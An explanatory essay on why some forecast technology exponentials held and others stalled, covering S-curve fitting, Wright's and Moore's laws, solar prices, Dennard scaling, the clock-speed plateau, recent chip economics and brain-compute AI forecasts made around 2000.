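# Why some predicted technology exponentials held and others never arrived

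## What does it mean for a forecast exponential to hold?

Technology forecasters try to predict how fast a technology will improve or get cheaper. One common method is to take a quantity that people have measured for years, calculate its annual percentage growth, and assume that rate will continue. The best-known example is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do a computer's arithmetic) was doubling at a regular pace. Forecasters have since made similar projections for solar panels, fusion experiments and artificial intelligence. In some cases the growth rate held for decades, and in others it changed. A few famous forecasts of very fast progress were not based on any measured trend.

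### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every unit of time. In symbols, N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt), where N₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. On a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, this growth appears as a straight line. The doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 0.693/g.

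In the usual form of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) translates into growth of about 40% a year. Starting from 1,000 transistors, that doubling gives 2,000 after two years, 32,000 after ten and about a million after twenty.

Small changes in the doubling time greatly change how much a quantity grows. The number of components on a chip at first doubled every year, then every 18 months, then every two years, according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. A forecast that assumed yearly doubling in a decade of two-year doubling would have correctly predicted exponential growth but overestimated the final number by a factor of 32. Saying that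 an exponential held therefore means little unless the claim specifies the quantity, the rate and the date.

### Two laws of falling cost

For costs the line slopes downwards. The generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = C₀ × e^(−rt)

Here C₀ is the initial cost and r is the rate of decline, which may be small, zero or negative. Farmer and Lafond compare three energy sources. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. The price of coal fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no clear trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive.

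Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes got cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. His law replaces time with cumulative production, x, meaning every unit that anyone has made so far:

cost = B × x^(−w)

B is a constant and w sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling x changes the cost to B × (2x)^(−w), which is the old cost multiplied by 2^(−w). That factor is the same whether production goes from 100 units to 200 or from a million to two million. Each doubling therefore cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), which is called the experience rate.

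Solar modules make a good worked example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a price of $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.377 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts. Capacity doubled 20.9 times in those 43 years and the price halved 8.14 times, so w is 8.14/20.9, or 0.39, and the experience rate is about 24%. (A footnote on the same page derives 19.3% from these figures, but it uses the price change per doubling as if it were w. The page's headline figure of 20% is an average over many studies and does not depend on the slip.)

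The same two endpoints fit the generalised Moore's law equally well, with prices falling by about 12% a year. Both laws fit because cumulative capacity grew roughly exponentially, by about 40% a year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit Devendra Sahal with the point that the two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows at rate g and costs fall at rate r, the exponent in Wright's law is w = r/g, and one cannot tell from a plot of costs which law is at work.

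The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the next doubling of solar capacity took ten years instead of two. Under the generalised Moore's law, which depends only on time, the price would still fall by 73% over that decade. Under Wright's law, which depends only on cumulative production, it would fall by 24%. Whether a government should subsidise panels depends mostly on which law is right. What's New Under the Sun, an economics newsletter, warns that a steady cost decline per doubling is weak evidence that production caused the decline, since progress from any other source would produce much the same pattern. A better test needs demand that rose for reasons other than price. Our World in Data cites one, a study of American weapons production in the Second World War, in which prices fell faster while wartime orders added to production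 experience and more slowly once the orders stopped. This supports the view that production experience lowers costs, at least for weapons.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever. The standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Its equation is

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current value, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation is that of an exponential. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks to nothing. In between, at half the ceiling, lies the inflection point, where the yearly gain stops rising and starts to fall.

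The three quantities in the table all start at 1, with initial growth rates that agree to within about 0.1%. The first grows exponentially, doubling every two years. The other two follow S-curves with the same k.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 64 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
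| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 28 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

The columns are practically the same for eight years. The lower S-curve is 6% below the exponential at year 12, 20% below at year 16, and at half the exponential's value at year 20, when it passes its inflection point. The percentage by which an S-curve has fallen behind the exponential is nearly the same as the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached, so data can show the bend clearly only after a good part of the growth is over.

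A forecaster in year 12 would have trouble detecting the 6% shortfall, because she has only the S-curve's values and no exponential column to compare them with. An exponential through the first and last of those values doubles every 2.03 years instead of every 2. Extended to year 28, it gives about 14,200, while the true value is 943.

The table also shows how little a higher ceiling buys. Raising it tenfold postpones the whole bend by 6.6 years.

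In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data on an S-curve, or sigmoid, carry plenty of information about the growth rate and hardly any about the ceiling. After the inflection point, the reverse is true. They also construct S-curves that grow perfectly exponentially up to half the ceiling and only then slow. Even unlimited, error-free measurements from the early period of such a curve would be compatible with any ceiling more than twice the highest value seen so far.

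Assuming an S-curve and letting the data set the ceiling also fails, and it tends to produce a ceiling that is too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that fits to early data usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current value, regardless of when the forecast is made. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds that the estimated ceiling can be too low even when 30% of the curve is already visible, though he also offers a statistical correction. World oil production is the classic example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected it to peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, and production was still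 rising when Sandberg and colleagues reviewed those forecasts in 2021.

A recent case is the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates this horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve ran closer to the points than METR's exponential did, but the comparison was uneven because the two fits measured error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest horizons dominated the fit, while METR fitted the logarithms, where a given percentage error counts the same for a weak model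 as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

Later evidence favoured the exponential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the plot as still exponential at its last update in May 2026, although it critiques METR's method. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, puts the Ge fit at the top of his list of S-curves that people called too early. AI's time horizon may still have a ceiling, but a curve fitted in February 2026 was a poor way to find one.

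A long exponential can be made of S-curves. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then jets took over and improved in turn. The record stopped at around 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model in which overall capability is the product of several S-curves that bend one after another. Growth continues until the last component bends, and then it stops. If real technologies work like this, extending the line partly assumes that someone will invent the next component in time, and the existing data points provide little evidence about whether anyone will.

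### Metrics, products and adoption

A forecast can also be right about one quantity and wrong about the one people cared about. Nagy and colleagues point out that no single number captures a technology's performance. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and even a "transistor" today is a different object from the separate component that once had that name. A trend in one measure may therefore not appear in another. In AI, for instance, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of recent acceleration on three of four capability measures.

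Whether solar power's exponential held can depend on which price is measured. The well-known trend is in the price of a module per watt, which has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. But the useful product is electricity from a working installation, which also needs mounting, wiring and labour. Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs have not fallen as fast in recent years. If, for example, modules made up half the cost of a system and the other costs stayed flat, ten years of 10% declines would cut the module price by 65% but the system price by only 33%.

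Adoption is also a separate question. Year after year, the International Energy Agency forecast in its *World Energy Outlook* that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing, as Alexander recounts. A forecaster who extended the trend in module prices and assumed that everything else would follow could have been right about modules but too optimistic about the cost of solar electricity. If she had also trusted the agency, she could have been far too pessimistic about how much solar the world would install.

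### Three ways a forecast can turn out

Forecasts of exponential progress have had three main outcomes:

- A measured trend continued. Transistor counts per chip kept doubling for decades after Moore first plotted them.
- A measured trend stopped. The record performance of fusion experiments climbed steeply for years and then flattened, and processor clock speed did much the same.
- Someone forecast rapid growth before anyone had measured a trend. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects by placing molecules one at a time, is the main example.

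The last two should not be counted together as failed exponentials, because they are evidence about different things. If a measured trend stops, extrapolation has failed, and one can ask what changed. A forecast made without a trend rested on an argument that a machine was possible and that progress would be quick once work began, so its failure is weak evidence about how far to trust an extrapolation from thirty years of data.

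These cases can't show how often trends last, because people remember technologies for what became of them. The economist William Nordhaus says in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that "history is written only about the victors," meaning that technologies that fail early never get into the data. The collection that Nagy and colleagues assembled has this problem because it includes only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. According to Our World in Data, most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, show no exponential fall in price as production grows.

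Studying only the trends that survived makes trends look more durable than they are, but selection can also make progress seem to be slowing. The essay *Metric selection bias* argues that writers use Moore's law to test whether progress is slowing, though they know of it only because its past was extraordinary. A metric chosen for a spectacular run will usually look more ordinary afterwards, just as a champion team tends to do a little worse the next season.

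## Why did transistor counts keep doubling when clock speeds stopped rising?

For about thirty years, each new generation of computer chips had more transistors than the last and also ran faster. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. In the mid-2000s, the clock speed of new PC processors levelled off just below 4 GHz, while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling. The same companies made these chips in the same factories, which makes this an unusually clean comparison between an exponential that held and one that stopped.

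### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's original forecast, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, so the factory throws away more of its output. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.

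The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw "no reason to believe" that this rate would not "remain nearly constant" for at least ten years. Ten doublings from 64 give 65,536, hence his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. According to EEJournal, an electronics magazine, he based the forecast on just five data points.

Moore had only five data points, but he also checked whether anything would prevent the growth from continuing. Engineers could already make components small enough to fit a quarter of a million into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to making every chip on a wafer work. His forecast therefore combined an extrapolation with an argument that the next ten years required engineering but no new science.

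The number of components on a chip doubled about every year from 1959 to 1975, growing about 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke this growth into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on gaps and wiring.

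He then asked which of the three could continue. Chips could still get bigger, and lines could still get narrower because they were far wider than atoms. But the best designs already packed their components so tightly that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Moore concluded that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His estimate fits the arithmetic fairly well, since 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

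Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, later found in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that transistor counts on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years, from the company's first microprocessor to the Pentium 4. Moore had predicted both that the doubling would slow and roughly what the new rate would be. He could do so because he knew which factors produced the growth.

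### Why shrinking improved everything at once

The voltage on one part of a transistor, the gate, controls whether current can flow through the rest. To switch the transistor, the circuit has to charge the gate, and the charge needed per volt is called the gate's capacitance.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. The table shows the effect of reducing both to 70% of their former values, the usual step between chip generations.

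| Quantity | Multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, thickness | 0.7 | the shrink itself |
| Voltage | 0.7 | engineers lower it in step |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | the gate has half the area, but its insulation is thinner |
| Current | 0.7 | falls with the voltage |
| Switching time | 0.7 | capacitance × voltage ÷ current |
| Possible clock speed | 1.43 | 1 ÷ 0.7 |
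| Energy per switch | 0.34 | capacitance × voltage² |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | energy per switch × clock speed |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 |

A chip of the same size now holds twice as many transistors and runs 43% faster without giving off more heat. If a square centimetre of finished silicon costs the same, each transistor costs half as much. Engineers did not have to trade speed against power or power against cost. Moore had already noticed part of this in 1965, when he wrote that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster on the same power per unit area.

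Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage as transistors shrink. If engineers shrink the transistor and raise the clock speed by 43% but leave the voltage alone, energy per switch falls by only 30%. Power per transistor then stays the same, and power per unit area slightly more than doubles. After five such generations, the same area of chip would give off 35 times as much heat. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

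Chipmakers did not always follow the table. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, mostly so that new chips would work with old equipment. They could do this because they had moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws significant current only when it switches, which cut a processor's power about tenfold. When that saving ran out, they began to lower the voltage, and it fell in step with transistor size until about 2001.

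### Paying for the next generation

Dennard's rules made smaller transistors worth having, but each generation also needed new machines, new materials and a new factory. By 2001 a modern chip factory cost well over $2 billion, according to Gelsinger. Cheaper transistors made new products possible, those products brought in more revenue, and chipmakers spent part of it on the next generation of smaller transistors.

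The industry planned around this loop. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, takes as its basic premise that the cost of each function, such as storing one bit, falls about 25% a year while the market for chips grows about 17% a year. It traces such targets to buyers, who expected a computer or phone to perform twice as well every two years at the same price. Doubling the functions at a flat price means that the cost of each one falls 29% a year.

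No chipmaker could develop a new generation of chips alone. Making smaller transistors requires machines that can print finer lines, light-sensitive chemicals that can record them and instruments that can find smaller defects, all from different suppliers. If one arrives two years late, the others sit idle. In 1992 the American industry association began to publish a shared schedule, and in 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues report that 839 experts sought a consensus for the 2001 edition on what the industry would have to develop over the next 15 years.

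For each year, the schedule set the width of a chip's lines, its voltage and the maximum number of defects on a wafer. Its editors coloured a number red when nobody knew how to achieve it in manufacturing. They warned that treating every figure as certain "would be a serious mistake".

Keeping to the doubling schedule took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much growth each one produces. By the time they wrote, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Since the rate of doubling had hardly changed, each researcher was producing about an eighteenth as much growth. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, according to an earlier version of the study reported in The Register's *Boffins fear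 we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the industry must double its research effort every ten years to keep transistor counts doubling every two years.

Percentage growth is the relevant measure for forecasting whether an exponential will continue, and by that measure progress became steadily harder. In absolute terms, though, each researcher accomplished far more in 2000 than in 1975, because a doubling added tens of millions of components to a chip rather than some tens of thousands.

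Moore's law therefore held partly because spending also grew exponentially. The industry could afford this because its sales grew roughly 17% a year, while the research effort it needed grew roughly 7%. A technology with the same physics but a market that stayed small would probably have slowed down much earlier.

### The forecasts of 10 GHz and more

Around 2000, clock speed looked like an even better trend than transistor count. Gelsinger reported that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in the 1990s. In 1989 Intel had predicted a processor running at over 250 megahertz (0.25 GHz) in 2000, but by the end of 2000 it was selling one at 1.5 GHz.

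On 5 February 2001, at the main annual conference of chip designers in San Francisco, Gelsinger predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform over a trillion operations a second. The industry roadmap published later that year gave a lower figure of 11.5 GHz for 2010. In *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, a New York Times article published a year after Gelsinger's talk, Markoff (2002) reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory, and that such results usually reached the market within several years.

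The older roadmap, from 1999, was accurate at first. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) noted that manufacturers were just reaching the 2.1 GHz the older roadmap had forecast for that year. The table compares the forecasts with the speeds PC processors reached.

| Forecast | For the year | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
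| 1999 roadmap | 2001 | 2.1 GHz | about 2 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |

Both forecasts allowed for slower growth but were still several times too high. Doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz in late 2000 would have given 48 GHz in late 2010, and Gelsinger's forecast was roughly half that. The roadmap's figures imply growth of 24% a year up to 2010, much slower than in the 1990s.

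By December 2006, it was obvious that clock speeds had fallen short of forecasts. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (Naffziger, 2006), a talk by a senior engineer at the chipmaker AMD, charts processor frequencies levelling off below 4 GHz and attributes this mainly to power limits. The 2007 roadmap cut its long-range forecast for clock speed growth to about 8% a year.

### Why clock speeds stopped below 4 GHz

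The power a chip uses for switching is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Each full cycle of charging and discharging takes an energy of C × V², and the chip goes through f cycles a second. The voltage counts twice because a higher voltage both puts more charge on the gate and makes each unit of charge cost more energy.

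Under Dennard scaling the falling V² paid for the rising f. Around 2001 the voltage nearly stopped falling, and the reason was leakage.

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a certain voltage, called the threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through anyway. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, changing the threshold by about 160 millivolts changes leakage by a factor of 100. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the energy that heat gives an electron depends on the temperature, not on the transistor's size.

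This also limits how far the supply voltage can fall. A transistor switches quickly only if its supply voltage is well above its threshold, so once engineers could no longer lower the threshold, lowering the supply made chips slower. Horowitz and colleagues cite Nose and Sakurai's finding that in the most efficient design, leakage power is about 30% of switching power. By 2005, supply voltage no longer fell automatically with each generation, and engineers had to choose it by trading speed against wasted power.

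The 2001 clock forecasts depended on a voltage forecast that failed. The roadmap expected high-performance processors to go from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.6 volts in 2010, and it allowed them 218 watts of power. Because switching power rises with the square of the voltage, a chip that used the full 218 watts at 0.6 volts would need about 600 watts, plus leakage, to do the same work at 1 volt. Nobody could cool such a chip at a price PC buyers would pay.

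Clock speed had also been growing in a way that could not last. Gelsinger split the 50-fold rise of the 1990s into a factor of about 13 from better manufacturing and about 4 from better design. Designers raised clock speed partly by dividing each instruction into more, shorter stages, so that the chip had less to do in each clock cycle. Horowitz and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons power per unit area rose 30-fold over the period, even though voltages were by then falling roughly as Dennard's rules required.

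Faster clocks were also becoming less useful. According to Gelsinger, the time to fetch data from main memory had barely changed while processors sped up 50-fold. A single fetch had once taken as long as a few instructions, but by 2001 it took as long as hundreds.

The forecasters largely knew about these limits. Dennard had noted in his 1974 paper that not every voltage can keep shrinking, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. When Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz, he also plotted where power was heading in the same paper and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. The Register (2001) quoted him as saying that no one "wants to carry a nuclear reactor in their laptop onto a plane".

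Forecasters who knew the physics still could not tell in advance whether somebody would find a way around the heat problem. The industry had faced a power crisis in the 1980s, and CMOS had solved it. Anyone who predicted in 1980 that heat would soon end progress would have been wrong for twenty years. In the 2000s, no replacement for CMOS was ready to solve the problem again.

Transistor counts could keep rising because they depended less on voltage than clock speeds did. Shrinking transistors at constant voltage and clock speed still halves the area of each one, but raises power per unit area by about 43%. Designers could offset much of that increase by switching off the parts of a chip that were not in use. If they had also raised clock speeds, power per unit area would have doubled every generation.

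### Did Moore's law fulfil itself?

Many people say Moore's law came true because the industry believed in it. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has to aim for the same, and suppliers who expect the doubling will build the machines for it. The roadmap lends some support to this view, since its editors described it as a challenge and asked what the industry needed to develop "to stay on Moore's Law and the other trends".

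The strong claim that belief set the pace does not fit the record. Transistor counts had been doubling for three decades before the first roadmap appeared in 1992. In the 1970s the pace halved, as Moore had predicted, when one source of progress ran out, and belief in annual doubling did not prevent the slowdown. Progress also ran ahead of the published schedule. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year ahead of the 1999 roadmap, and expected to reach the next one two years early.

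In the 2001 roadmap, the same experts set targets for both transistor counts and clock speeds. They expected growth in the number of transistors on a processor to slow to one doubling every three years. Instead, Intel went from 42 million transistors on the Pentium 4 in 2000 to 1.17 billion on a six-core desktop processor in 2010, doubling the count every 2.1 years. The experts also expected clock speeds to keep climbing, but they stopped rising. If shared expectations had decided the outcome, both predictions should have been close.

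A weaker version of this claim is more believable. Where it was physically possible to keep shrinking transistors, a shared schedule probably helped hundreds of companies be ready at the same time, and it made large investments less risky. The schedule may also explain why progress was so regular. We can't know how much slower the industry would have been without it, since there is no second semiconductor industry to compare it with.

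### Many slower processors instead of one fast one

After clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers used their growing supply of transistors to improve performance another way, by putting several complete processors, called cores, on each chip. Gelsinger had proposed this in 2001.

Two cores running at half speed do the same amount of work as one running at full speed, but they use less power because a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Power is proportional to clock speed times the square of the voltage. If the voltage drops to, say, 75% of the original, the two cores together use 2 × 0.75² × 0.5, or 56%, of the single core's power.

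Bigger cores were also a poor use of transistors. Gelsinger credits his colleague Fred Pollack with the rule of thumb that doubling a core's area makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. Using the added area for a second core instead can double the work done, if there is enough work for both.

That condition is a serious one. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the benefit of adding processors. If s is that part's share of the original running time and n is the number of processors, the program speeds up by a factor of

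1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s, the share of a program's single-core running time that can't be split among cores, is 10%, four cores make the program about 3.1 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Faster clocks had sped up nearly every program without anyone rewriting it, so adding cores did not fully replace them. Owners of ordinary software noticed the difference, and programmers had to learn to write for parallel machines.

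Some work divides almost perfectly among many processors. To draw a picture, a computer does similar calculations for millions of separate points, so engineers had built graphics processors (GPUs) with many small arithmetic units. Training a neural network suits the same chips because it consists mostly of a huge number of similar multiplications and additions.

The exponential continued for this kind of work. Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, almost entirely after clock speeds had stalled. It found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, and every 2.07 years among those used for machine learning. Ponce, a data designer who charted a related dataset, puts the best value available at about 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 and over 50 billion in 2022. That 100-fold gain means the value doubled about every 2.1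 years.

A forecaster in 2001 who extended the trend in operations per dollar would have been roughly right about 2010, even without knowing that the operations would come from graphics chips, whereas extending the trend in clock speed gave a badly wrong forecast.

### Density, cost and performance in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the trends that used to move together under Dennard scaling had come far apart.

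Transistor density now grows slowly. Each new generation once fitted twice as many transistors into the same area. The newest process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, fits at least 15% more than its predecessor, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. TSMC says the new process also offers either 15% more speed or 30% lower power use.

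The cost of a transistor has stopped falling. Design & Reuse reported in 2025 that a wafer cost about $20,000 on TSMC's "3-nanometre" process and would cost $30,000 or more on the new "2-nanometre" process. If the new wafer costs 1.5 times as much and holds 1.15 times as many transistors, each transistor costs about 30% more. Density would have to rise by 50% to keep the cost per transistor the same.

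Sources disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* cites an analysis by Milind Shah of Google in which the cost stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, in production since 2012, and has stayed flat since. The consultancy Simon-Kucher dates the reversal to the 2-nanometre generation. If Shah is right, the economic half of Moore's original argument failed more than a decade ago, and most people kept calling the remaining trend Moore's law.

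Fewer companies can afford each new generation of chip manufacturing. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The machines that print the finest lines now cost about $220 million each, and the next model about $380 million.

Transistor counts still seem to follow the old trend when counted per processor, but they have grown more slowly per piece of silicon. Nvidia's P100, an AI processor from 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The company's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two large pieces joined in one package. From the P100 to Blackwell, the count doubled every 2.1 years per processor and every 2.9 years per piece of silicon.

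Performance per dollar has improved much faster than cost per transistor. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. With only twelve quarters of data, the estimate has a range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

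A longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation. Epoch AI calculates that it gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar, which over nine years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

Since the GB300 has only about 14 times as many transistors as the P100, most of the gain came from using them better. Designers gave more of the chip to the one type of calculation neural networks need. They also adopted less precise arithmetic, which takes fewer transistors per operation. Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits, so lower precision alone does not raise the figure.

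These figures use a chip's theoretical peak performance and its purchase price. The purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and the building, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes for its own series. It also includes the seller's profit. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own v6e chip gave about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in late 2025, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Part of any future rise in performance per dollar could therefore come from thinner margins rather than better chips.

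## How did the AI forecasts made around 2000 turn out?

Around 2000, several writers used the falling price of computing to predict when machines would match human intelligence. The best known were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. All of them estimated how many operations a brain performs per second, worked out when computers would match that rate, and argued that suitable software would arrive at about the same time or some years later. Most of the dates they predicted for the hardware have now passed.

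### Estimates of the brain's computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a job similar to the retina's. He estimated that a retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's work takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this reasoning matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

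Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

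*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound of roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gave 2 × 10¹⁶ from a similar calculation, with 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, used 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each region of the brain does and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail.

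The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. Kurzweil argued that this hardly matters, because even an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on how fast computers improve. A thousandfold error moves the date by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by 21 years if it doubles every 2.1 years, as graphics processors' performance per dollar did from 2008 to 2022.

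The method had already produced a failed forecast in 1978. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of one million. He thought engineers could close it in ten years, and he expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

### How fast they expected hardware to improve

The growth of computing power looked especially strong in the late 1990s. Moravec estimated that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the time he wrote. Bostrom used doubling times of both 12 and 18 months in his calculations, and warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expected the yearly doubling to continue, so that a $1,000 computer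 would match the brain by 2019.

Kurzweil also believed that the growth rate was itself growing. He plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and fitted this curve to them:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 2.5 billion for the year 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023. Its doubling time shrinks from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2022, but the actual doubling time for graphics processors over most of that period was about 25 months.

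The table compares the forecasts with what happened. For supercomputers it uses the speed of the world's fastest machine on the standard benchmark.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | supercomputer | 2010 | 2013 |
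| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | about 2022 |
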